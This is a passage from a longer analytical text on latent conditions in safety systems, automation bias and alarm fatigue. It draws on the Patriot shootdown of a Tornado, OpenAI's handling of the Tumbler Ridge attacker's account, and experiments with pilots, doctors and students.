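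Most of the factors the board identified were in place before the Tornado took off. The classification criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although the crew needed to recognise only those that Iraq might have. Training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system but had given them too little practice in spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. These were latent conditions, while the aircraft's silent transponder and its path towards the battery were local triggers.

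The crew's only possible active error was the launch, and it followed the rules they had. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

In a report summary published in 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot system as a whole and found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This suited defence against heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in Iraq while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about as many false alarms as correct flags. The board recommended giving operators more involvement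 and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible.

The automatic protocol shows why Reason stopped calling every latent condition a failure. The Defense Science Board judged the defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. The protocol's speed and the trust placed in it helped in that defence, but they became dangerous when nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

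### Tumbler Ridge: a danger below the threshold

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them children, at home and at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, an automated system detected the attacker's account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. After the police named the attacker, the company discovered a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed.

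On this version of events, the classifier caught the case and the reviewers applied the rule as written, so there may have been no active error. The main latent condition was therefore the referral threshold, and the weak detection of repeat offenders was another. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the same user's account.

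Accounts differ on what happened inside the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees discussed contacting the police and that management decided against it. In lawsuits filed in California in September 2026, survivors allege that OpenAI knew the attacker was planning violence and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a further allegation, which OpenAI denies, that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police.

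If the plaintiffs are right, staff recognised the danger and managers overrode them. That would be an active error by managers, whom Reason's scheme usually associates with latent errors. The label depends on facts still in dispute. If reviewers found the case below the threshold, the investigation should focus on how OpenAI wrote the threshold, but if they recommended a referral, it should focus on who could reject the recommendation and why.

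The courts have not settled the matter. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a court to review the commissioner's demand for documents.

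On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered that the attacker's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the police investigation is also continuing. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The logs should help outsiders judge how alarming the conversations were, but they can't show what employees recommended or why managers decided as they did.

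A lower threshold for referrals would also have drawbacks. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues for more openness about how companies handle such cases instead of more reports to the police. Many people discuss violence with a chatbot because they are writing fiction, following the news or frightened. A lower threshold could therefore send police to many harmless people, and Kenwood shows how badly one such visit can go. It is also uncertain whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented an attack the following February.

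Under OpenAI's current procedure, described in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers assess flagged accounts and can escalate the most serious ones for deeper investigation. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company still decides for itself what counts as an imminent and credible risk. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest technology law clinic, argues that lawmakers have not yet specified what AI companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour.

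### One decision can weaken several layers

Latent conditions matter for independence because a single decision can affect more than one layer. Reason's 1990 paper explains this by distinguishing general types of failure from their tokens, the particular problems each type produces. Poor training, for example, is a type whose tokens may include heavy workload, ignorance of the system and failure to recognise hazards. Each of these can lead to many different errors. Correcting the errors one at a time may never address the cause, whereas better training could remove a whole class of them.

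The same mechanism can make a chain of checks look stronger than it is. Suppose OpenAI had added a second reviewer with the same instructions in the Tumbler Ridge case. If the written threshold excluded users who did not describe a target, means and timing, two careful reviewers would both have let the case through. Extra reviewers protect against mistakes in applying a rule, but they can't make up for a flaw in the rule unless they are allowed to look beyond it.

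The Patriot crew depended on their computer's classification in a similar way. Of the factors the board of inquiry identified, broad classification criteria made the computer more likely to mistake an aircraft for a missile, and training made the crew more likely to believe it. The missing communications equipment, another of the board's factors, made it less likely that a headquarters with a wider view of the airspace would correct them both.

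A decision about equipment can do as much damage as one about training. In a separate lawsuit, a student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that Omnilert's software failed to detect the gunman's weapon. Matthews reports that the complaint also accuses the company of not adequately disclosing limits related to camera placement, lighting and distance. No court has established either claim. But a badly placed camera could cause both the software and a person watching the same feed to fail, as glare could with Queensland's traffic cameras.

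A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a classifier and a team of reviewers both examine every case, and either can trigger action by catching a dangerous one. In nine weeks out of ten, each misses 5% of dangerous cases. In the tenth week, the team is short-staffed, so managers raise the classifier's threshold to reduce the queue, the reviewers rush, and each layer misses 50%. Assume that dangerous cases arrive at a steady rate and that the two layers fail independently within any one week.

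Averaged over all weeks, each layer misses 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5% of dangerous cases. Multiplying the averages gives an expected joint miss rate of about 0.9%. The real rate is

0.9 × (0.05 × 0.05) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.027,

or about 2.7%, three times as high. More than nine in ten of the joint misses happen in the understaffed weeks. Neither layer influences the other in this example. The staffing decision affects both, so an organisation that tests them only in normal weeks will find two reliable layers and no sign of dependence.

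### Hindsight and the search for causes

An inquiry that looks for latent conditions after an accident will almost certainly find some, because every organisation has imperfect training records and procedures that somebody ignores. Reason accepted that all systems contain latent failures, and suggested that accidents become more likely as their number rises. That suggestion is hard to test without a rule for counting them. Kenwood's training problems could be one latent condition or several, depending on whether an investigator counts the missing attendance logs, the lack of individual sessions and the infrequent meetings separately.

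Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge what came before it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), using accounts of events such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than people who didn't know it did. Learning the outcome also changed which earlier facts they considered relevant. An accident investigator can make the same mistake by treating a warning as obvious when it was one of hundreds at the time.

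Professional reviewers are vulnerable to a related bias. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers prepared two versions of each case, which described the same care and differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

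This affects how much weight to give the three cases. The Kenwood investigators knew that police had handcuffed innocent teenagers, and the British board knew that the Tornado was friendly. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account also came after the attack. The company had revised its criteria months earlier, but anyone applying them to this account in February 2026 knew what its owner had done. The statement is therefore weak evidence of what a reviewer would decide about a similar account today.

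Reason came to share some of these doubts. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, he warned that investigators might now be giving too much weight to causes remote from the accident in time and place. Factors such as national culture or a shortage of money affect many organisations at once, so they do little to explain why one has an accident and another does not, and managers often can't change them. These are reasons to stop an inquiry at the conditions somebody could have fixed, such as the display on the principal's phone or the criteria in the Patriot's computer.

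Reason continued to support the search for latent conditions. The chapter *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, from the 2008 book *The Human Contribution*, praises organisations that assume an apparently isolated error has many earlier causes and that watch for new ways active errors and latent conditions could combine. Assuming earlier causes is a sensible working habit because it stops managers from closing an investigation too early, but it is too accommodating as a theory of accidents, since someone who makes that assumption can treat any error as confirmation.

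### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that an inquiry stops too soon and blames the last person involved. In her 2019 paper "Moral Crumple Zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares that person's position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

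The Patriot crew fits this description well. They were formally responsible for the launch, had about a minute to think, and had learned to trust the computer. An inquiry that blamed only their judgement would have left the broad criteria in place for the next crew.

Elish's idea fits Kenwood less well because it applies to people with limited control, and the principal had more control than the Patriot crew. The principal had a confusing display and perhaps little training, but also had eleven minutes between the cancellation and the call to the resource officer and, according to the school system, was supposed to contact the central safety staff. One can fairly hold the principal responsible for the call and the school system for making the mistake easy. The school system's first response focused on retraining and reminders, which would leave the display and the dispatch procedure as they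 were.

Reason pointed out in 2000 that managers have an interest in separating an individual's error from the institution's responsibility. They can also have an interest in the reverse, because if a company attributes a decision to a threshold, it may seem that nobody made it, even though somebody wrote the threshold and somebody had the power to make an exception. That is why the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are trying to establish who decided against a referral. Calling a weakness a latent condition identifies when and where it arose, but whether anyone deserves blame for it depends on what they knew and what else they could have done.

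### Testing a latent condition before an accident

Reason wrote in 1990 that the idea of latent failures would be of little use if investigators could identify them only in retrospect, for one accident in one system. Researchers would need to find general indicators of a system's health, comparable to a white blood cell count, and show that they were connected with accidents across many different systems. Reason admitted that the theory's terms were still too vague for that.

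One study that Reason cited compared safe and unsafe companies that were similar in other respects. Top management's concern with safety distinguished them best, followed by an effective safety information system. Including safe companies is a major improvement on studying accidents alone, because it shows whether a supposed cause is less common where things go well. But rating "concern with safety" requires judgement, and hindsight could influence the ratings if the raters know a company's accident record.

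A claim about a latent condition is easier to test when it describes something an inspector can observe. For example, two inspectors could use a phone to check the claim that "a person who enlarges the image on a phone may not see that the alert has been cancelled." "Training was inadequate" is harder to test, because an inspector who knew of an accident might disagree with one who didn't.

The claim should also predict how a layer will perform. At Kenwood, it would predict that staff who open alerts from text messages act on more cancelled alerts than staff who use the app. The school system could test this in a drill by sending both groups alerts, cancelling some, and counting how many people in each group still tried to call the police. If the two groups did equally well, the display would probably not be an important weakness, however plausible it looked after the event. The school system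 also had records of the thousands of alerts staff had received since 2023. Before October 2025, an auditor could have used them to check how often someone passed on a cancelled alert.

The air-defence case would be well suited to testing in a simulator. Crews could face the same mixture of missiles and friendly aircraft, including some aircraft with dead transponders, while the computer used either broad or narrow classification criteria. If the broad criteria were a latent condition, they should lead to more launches at friendly aircraft. The experiment would also have to count the missiles that got through, because narrower criteria could cause crews to miss some.

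Tumbler Ridge is much harder to test in advance, because attacks are rare and a company seldom learns what a banned user would have done. OpenAI could give reviewers a sample of old flagged accounts, remove anything that revealed what happened later, and ask them to apply both the old and the new criteria. This would measure how many more people reviewers would refer to the police under the new criteria and how often they agreed with each other, but not how many attacks the extra referrals would prevent.

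## Automation bias: accepting a wrong output

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a wrong classification. Psychologists call following a wrong automated output an error of commission. An error of omission is a failure to act because the automated system gave no warning, as when a driver doesn't brake for a trailer across the road because the dashboard shows no alert. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, acting on a false alarm is an error of commission, and leaving the missed case alone is an error of omission.

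In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues applied the term to both kinds of error when they result from using automated cues as a mental shortcut, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition includes a cause, and researchers still disagree about whether it is the right one.

### What else can look like automation bias

Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated process, in which an operator detects fewer malfunctions than when running the process by hand. Automation bias concerns the decision the operator makes after monitoring. The two overlap most in errors of omission, since an operator who has stopped watching the gauges will also fail to act on what they show.

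Even an excellent aid is sometimes wrong, so a person who is justified in trusting it can still accept a wrong output. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) therefore counts an error as automation bias only if the person also had access to contrary evidence, meaning information that someone with the expertise for the role could have recognised as contradicting the output. It also excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload.

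By that standard, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is a doubtful example of automation bias, because they had only about a minute to decide and it is unclear what they could have recognised in time. Jovchevski and colleagues do cite the Patriot losses as an example, and report that operators had noticed incorrect displays.

A third possibility is lack of skill. A doctor who accepts a wrong "normal" label may be unable to hear the heart murmur and would have called the recording normal without any software.

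### Wrong outputs and an unaided baseline

To measure automation bias, an experimenter needs cases in which the output is wrong, because accepting a correct output looks the same whether or not the person checked it. A good classifier is rarely wrong in ordinary work, so experimenters usually plant errors.

The experimenter also needs to measure an unaided baseline, how well the same people do on the same cases without the software's output. Suppose 100 doctors examine a scan that software wrongly labels normal, and 50 accept the label. If 30 of the 100 would have called the scan normal without the software, it accounts for only 20 of the 50 errors.

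A well-known study of mammogram reading lacks this baseline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The gap shows that the suggestions strongly influenced these readers, but it combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the readers would have scored 60% alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have scored 30%, the gain was about 50 points and the loss about 10.

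*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* got its baseline by asking people for a judgement before they saw the AI's output, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, also favours counting only switches from a right answer to a wrong one. This separates automation bias from lack of skill, but it can't capture errors of omission, because when the aid gives no warning, there is no suggestion to switch to. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges this limitation in its own design. A separate group working without the aid can provide a baseline for both kinds of error.

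### When following the aid is rational

Suppose a person judges 80% of cases correctly, an aid judges 95% correctly, and the person can't tell which of the aid's outputs are wrong. If the person follows every output, they get 95 of 100 cases right and accept five wrong outputs. If their errors are independent of the aid's, they would have judged about four of those five correctly alone. In an experiment that used only cases where the aid is wrong, their accuracy would fall from 80% without the aid to zero with it, even though they have no better policy than following it.

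Checking also has a cost. If an output is wrong with probability *p*, a check exposes the error with probability *d*, exposing it avoids a loss *L*, and the check costs *k*, then checking is worthwhile when

*pdL* > *k*.

If one output in 1,000 is wrong and a two-minute check catches nine in ten errors, reviewers spend about 37 hours checking for each error they find. That may be worthwhile when the error is a fault in an aircraft engine, but not when it is a misaddressed letter.

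The calculation changes once contrary evidence is in view. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time and a separate gauge 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and the two disagree about which of two equally likely states the system is in. The probability that the aid is right is then

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16.

The aid's good record can justify not looking at the gauge, but it can't justify siding with the aid after looking.

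### The flight-simulator experiments

The founding experiments on automation bias gave pilots and students evidence that contradicted the automation. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared crews using a paper checklist with crews using two electronic versions during a simulated engine emergency. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% complied although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With the paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

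The 25% matters as much as the 75% because it shows that a quarter of the pilots would probably have chosen the wrong engine anyway. Accounts of the emergency also differ. Skitka's report to NASA on later experiments, *Automation*, describes a choice between two damaged engines, which is easier to get wrong than a choice between a burning engine and a healthy one.

Skitka's own first experiment had a clearer baseline. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and what to do about them. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

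The aid improved performance overall, but students who had it overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| The 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
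| The 12 that it missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about eleven more correct responses on the first group of 88 events and about six fewer on the second group of 12. If all errors are equally serious, the aid helped overall. If an error in the second group is twice as serious as one in the first, the students would have done better without it. They would have done even better by checking the gauges, which they knew to be accurate, after each announcement.

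Skitka then tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the individuals, even though both members knew they were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so the result may not apply to a colleague whose only task is to watch.

### The attention account

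In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people distribute their attention. An operator who finds that an aid is usually right gives less attention to checking it and more to other work. Because the aid seldom fails, this seldom has bad consequences, and the habit grows stronger. When a fault does occur, the operator either doesn't look at the evidence or looks at it without taking it in.

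The account explains why a very reliable aid can leave people badly prepared for its failures. It also fits several influences on automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues take from the review. The bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis, and it depends on workload, time limits and who is accountable for the task.

However, competing tasks can't be the whole explanation. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed evidence of automation bias in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart trace. Skitka's students had several tasks, and if the aid had let them move their attention from the gauges to the target, one might expect them to track it better than students without the aid, but they didn't. Parasuraman and Manzey's account can explain both findings if people save effort even when no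 other task requires it, though this makes the account harder to refute.

### Heart sounds and a failing aid

An aid can also deteriorate while people are using it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors and final-year medical students would notice. The 48 participants were 18 students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a visual trace of the sound and a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system.

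The researchers set the recommendations by hand. They told participants the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with the trace of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they classified the sound. The others classified it first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Their first answers served as the unaided baseline.

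Average accuracy with the aid fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, while unaided accuracy held steady. In the first block, participants did worse than the system's 90%, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted all its outputs. In the other three blocks, they did better than the system but worse than the unaided baseline. They caught some of its errors but adopted others they would not have made alone.

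Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said it had become less reliable.

Some of this is understandable, because people who make mistakes themselves can't assume that every disagreement is the system's error. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of the sounds correctly, with errors independent of the system's. The doctor would disagree with a 90% accurate system on about 26% of recordings. The disagreement would rise to 44% if the system were 60% accurate and to 50% if it were 50% accurate, an increase that is easy to overlook or to blame on difficult recordings. But in the last block they would disagree on 80% of recordings, which should have been obvious.

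Schlicker and colleagues expected people who made their own judgment before seeing the recommendation to be better at resisting wrong recommendations. In the last block, these people got 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. This apparent harm is uncertain because individual scores varied widely and, with 24 people in each group, the 12.5-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points. Across all four blocks, the two groups performed about equally. The experiment gives little evidence that judging first helped, which conflicts with an earlier finding by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) that such techniques can reduce over-reliance.

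The researchers tentatively suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. Those who judged first lost confidence in their unaided answers before they lost trust in the system, although their answers were no less accurate. Participants had heard that the system was 96% accurate, so they could reasonably assume that a disagreement was their own mistake.

Schlicker and colleagues state several limits. More than a third of the participants were still in training, and all of them worked in a quiet laboratory on one isolated task, without a patient or any other clinical information. The system's reliability fell quickly and always in the same order, so the researchers can't rule out order effects. They also can't tell whether the wrong recommendations or the mismatched traces contributed more to the results in the last block. Real malfunctions may be subtler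 or intermittent, and tired doctors with other duties may find them harder to detect. The baseline comes from only 24 people.

### Where the results conflict

People accepted wrong outputs at very different rates in recent experiments. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI help (about 7%), an expert abandoned a correct first estimate because of a wrong output. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports automation bias rates of 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other on a military identification task. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nursing staff, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting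 them less than the correct ones.

Some of this variation comes from what the researchers count. The pathologists' 7% is a share of all their estimates, including those where the AI system was right. The nurses' 50% is a share of wrong recommendations only, and it includes any mistakes they would have made unaided. Neither figure is a general rate of automation bias.

Other studies find the opposite tendency. The nursing study contrasts its results with those of Küper and colleagues (2025), whose 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement rather than on AI advice. Participants in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment would have done better to accept all the advice, so a warning against over-reliance would have been poor guidance for them.

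Researchers also disagree about whether experience helps. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of middle-ear infections, uses an index that exceeds 1 when the aid tends to mislead people. The index was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for clinicians with at least eleven years' experience. In the mammogram study, even very experienced readers fell from 82.3% correct with right suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones, though beginners fell further. But experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, and Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. One possible reason for these differences is that experienced radiologists have spent years reading scans unaided, while experienced pilots of automated aircraft have spent years watching the automation work.

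Evidence on time pressure is also mixed. In Rosbach's study, time pressure did not make pathologists follow wrong outputs more often, but when they did follow one, their estimates were further off than without time pressure.

### One name for several causes

Alberdi (2009) objects that terms such as "over-reliance" misdescribe what happens when people err with computer support. The argument draws partly on mammogram readers whose software failed to mark a tumour. Several mechanisms could lead a person to agree with a wrong output, and a researcher can't tell which one did from the agreement alone. According to Alberdi, such terms encourage organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all of the causes.

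Kahn and colleagues present the British Post Office scandal as a notable case of automation bias, because a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices, despite substantial evidence of errors. But they also quote a researcher who blames a "gross failure of management". The outcome is the same whether managers sincerely trust a computer or ignore contrary evidence because it is inconvenient.

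People can follow a wrong output in at least three ways: they don't look at the contrary evidence, they look at it without taking it in, or they understand it but still give the output more weight. Jovchevski and colleagues use "weak automation bias" for cases where a person doesn't consult the evidence, and "strong automation bias" for cases where the person attends to it but still follows the output.

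Skitka tried to separate neglect from discounting with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined a cockpit in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students were given both readings and told how reliable each source was. They generally sided with the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant gave the same result, so Skitka concluded that the simulator participants had followed wrong instructions because they failed to check them. A later study by Lyell and colleagues (2017) of 120 final-year medical students using a simulated prescribing system supports this conclusion. Students who received wrong advice made more errors than a group without the system, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was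 wrong.

In the car and nuclear scenarios, participants also preferred acting to doing nothing, whichever source recommended it. In Skitka's earlier experiments, the wrong instructions were to act when the gauges implied either no action or a different one. Some of the errors that looked like deference to a computer may therefore have come from a bias towards action.

Some people follow a wrong output after forming the right view themselves, so neglect can't explain every case. The heart-sound participants who judged first had listened to every recording before they saw a recommendation. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people judged from a partner's record whether that partner would cooperate in a game. Among those who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged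 them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. Participants had the same evidence in each case, so the label itself must have affected their choices.

Neglect and trust can both operate in one task. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations, some of them wrong. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, which fits the neglect explanation, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer, which fits the trust explanation.

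Errors of commission and omission may also have partly different causes. Students whom Skitka taught about both errors followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training) but overlooked just as many unannounced events. This may be because knowing about the danger helps people question an instruction on the screen, which is no help when an event comes without one.

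Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however unsure the person feels. This is their answer to a sceptic who could object that people who abandon a correct judgement are sometimes deferring rationally, because they have little confidence in themselves and good reason to respect the system. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system has too little data on applicants with irregular incomes, but defers to it about one of them because it has usually been right. This is a convincing example of misplaced trust, because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the output. The trust would be equally misplaced if the applicant defaulted, so a decision can be biased even when the outcome isn't wrong.

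A better test is whether deferring improves a person's results over many cases. In 67 cases, the pathologists in Rosbach's study replaced their own estimate with a contradictory one from the AI, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. The difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that they knew when to defer. How an organisation should respond depends on why people accept wrong outputs. Putting the contrary evidence beside the output could help someone who doesn't look for it, but would do much less for someone who has already seen it and trusts the machine over it.

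## Alarm fatigue: dismissing a correct flag

Automation bias leads people to accept wrong outputs, but people also dismiss correct ones. A common cause of these dismissals is alarm fatigue, in which people who have seen many flags that needed no action pay less attention to new flags and respond to them less.

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where staff get two kinds of flag. A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when it measures an abnormal state or develops a fault. Record-keeping software displays an alert when, for example, a doctor prescribes a drug that the patient's file lists as an allergy. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) treats alarms and alerts separately because they have different sources and call for different responses.

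### Overload, distrust and habit

The term "alarm fatigue" covers at least three processes. People become overloaded when signals arrive faster than they can notice or sort them. They become distrustful when they learn from false alarms that a flag usually means nothing. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect, and the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a 1984 book about it. People can also dismiss flags out of habit, without considering their content.

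Overload, distrust and habit lead to different predictions. Overload should ease as soon as fewer signals arrive at once. Distrust depends on the share of flags that are correct, so it could develop even on a quiet ward. Habit could make a person dismiss a new and serious warning because it looks like the old ones, and it can also develop in people who approve a software agent's commands all day.

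Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One described alerts as "part of the furniture" and admitted to overlooking some. Another compared dismissing them to a game of whack-a-mole. Some said that making a mistake had broken this habit only temporarily. Many did not feel fatigued by alerts they could recognise and dismiss at a glance, so a quick dismissal is not always a sign of fatigue.

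The cry wolf effect is not universal. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that hazard warnings become less effective at prompting people to act when a high share of them are false alarms. But *Reconsidering the "Conventional Wisdom"*, a survey about weather emergencies, did not support the usual assumption that false alarms make people see a danger as less severe. The survey asked about beliefs, and people can still believe a storm is dangerous but become slower to leave home.

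### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways of responding to a warning system. Compliance means acting on a flag, while reliance means taking the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong and carrying on with other work. Meyer's example is a cockpit system that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot who acts when the warning comes on is complying, and one who doesn't look for ice because the warning is off is relying on the system.

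Compliance with flags should depend on the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct), and reliance on the absence of a flag should depend on the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged cases that are harmless). In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, about 8% of the flags are correct and 99.99% of the unflagged cases are harmless, so it is reasonable to doubt that classifier's flags and still trust it when it doesn't flag a case.

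*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested both responses in a simulated chemical plant. In the first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. The students decided whether to send each container back for rework, and they could not check the alarms. The researchers varied how common faults were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were correct, and told each student the true percentage. A right decision gained as many points as a wrong one lost, so the best policy was to answer every alarm if more than half were correct and none if fewer than half were.

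By the second half of the experiment, students answered almost all alarms when 70% or more were correct, but only about 16% when 10% were correct. Of the 35 students whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered only some, and three answered practically all. Answering only some alarms is a poor way to score points. If 30% of alarms are correct, a student who answers 30% at random makes the right decision 58% of the time, compared with 70% for one who ignores them all. But the student who answers some alarms still catches some real faults that would be missed by ignoring every alarm.

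In the three groups where silence most reliably meant there was no fault, every student relied on it almost completely. A student in the 10% group who also ignored the alarms was right about nine in ten of them but missed every fault.

In later experiments in the series, students could check an alarm against other data. They ignored far fewer correct alarms, even when checking took more effort, although extra work on other tasks also affected their responses. Much of the cry wolf effect in the first experiment therefore occurred because students had no way to tell a true alarm from a false one.

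Researchers disagree about how separate compliance and reliance are. Meyer expected false alarms to reduce mainly compliance, and misses to reduce mainly reliance. Manzey and colleagues cite several experiments that support this and several in which false alarms reduced both. If false alarms reduce both, a person who has stopped believing the flags might at least start looking for dangers unprompted.

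People can also reject most false alarms and still trust a system too much when it flags nothing. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), participants inspected products for defects with help from an AI system. They seldom accepted its false alarms, but in one experiment, those whose system gave no explanations missed 43.1% of the defects it had failed to mark. That figure includes defects they would have missed without any help.

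### When ignoring a flag is rational

Suppose a flag is right with probability *p*, responding to a correct flag avoids a harm *H*, and responding costs *k* whether or not the flag is right. Someone who ignores the flag can expect to lose *pH*. Someone who responds loses *k*. Responding is therefore worthwhile when

*pH* > *k*, or equivalently *p* > *k*/*H*.

The earlier rule for checking an output has the same form, but there *p* was the probability that the output was wrong.

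With 9 correct flags out of 109, the probability *p* that a flag is correct is about 0.083, so responding is worthwhile if the harm avoided is more than about 12 times the burden of responding. A two-minute walk to a bedside is easily worthwhile when the danger is a cardiac arrest, but an emergency factory shutdown may not be when the danger is a spoiled batch.

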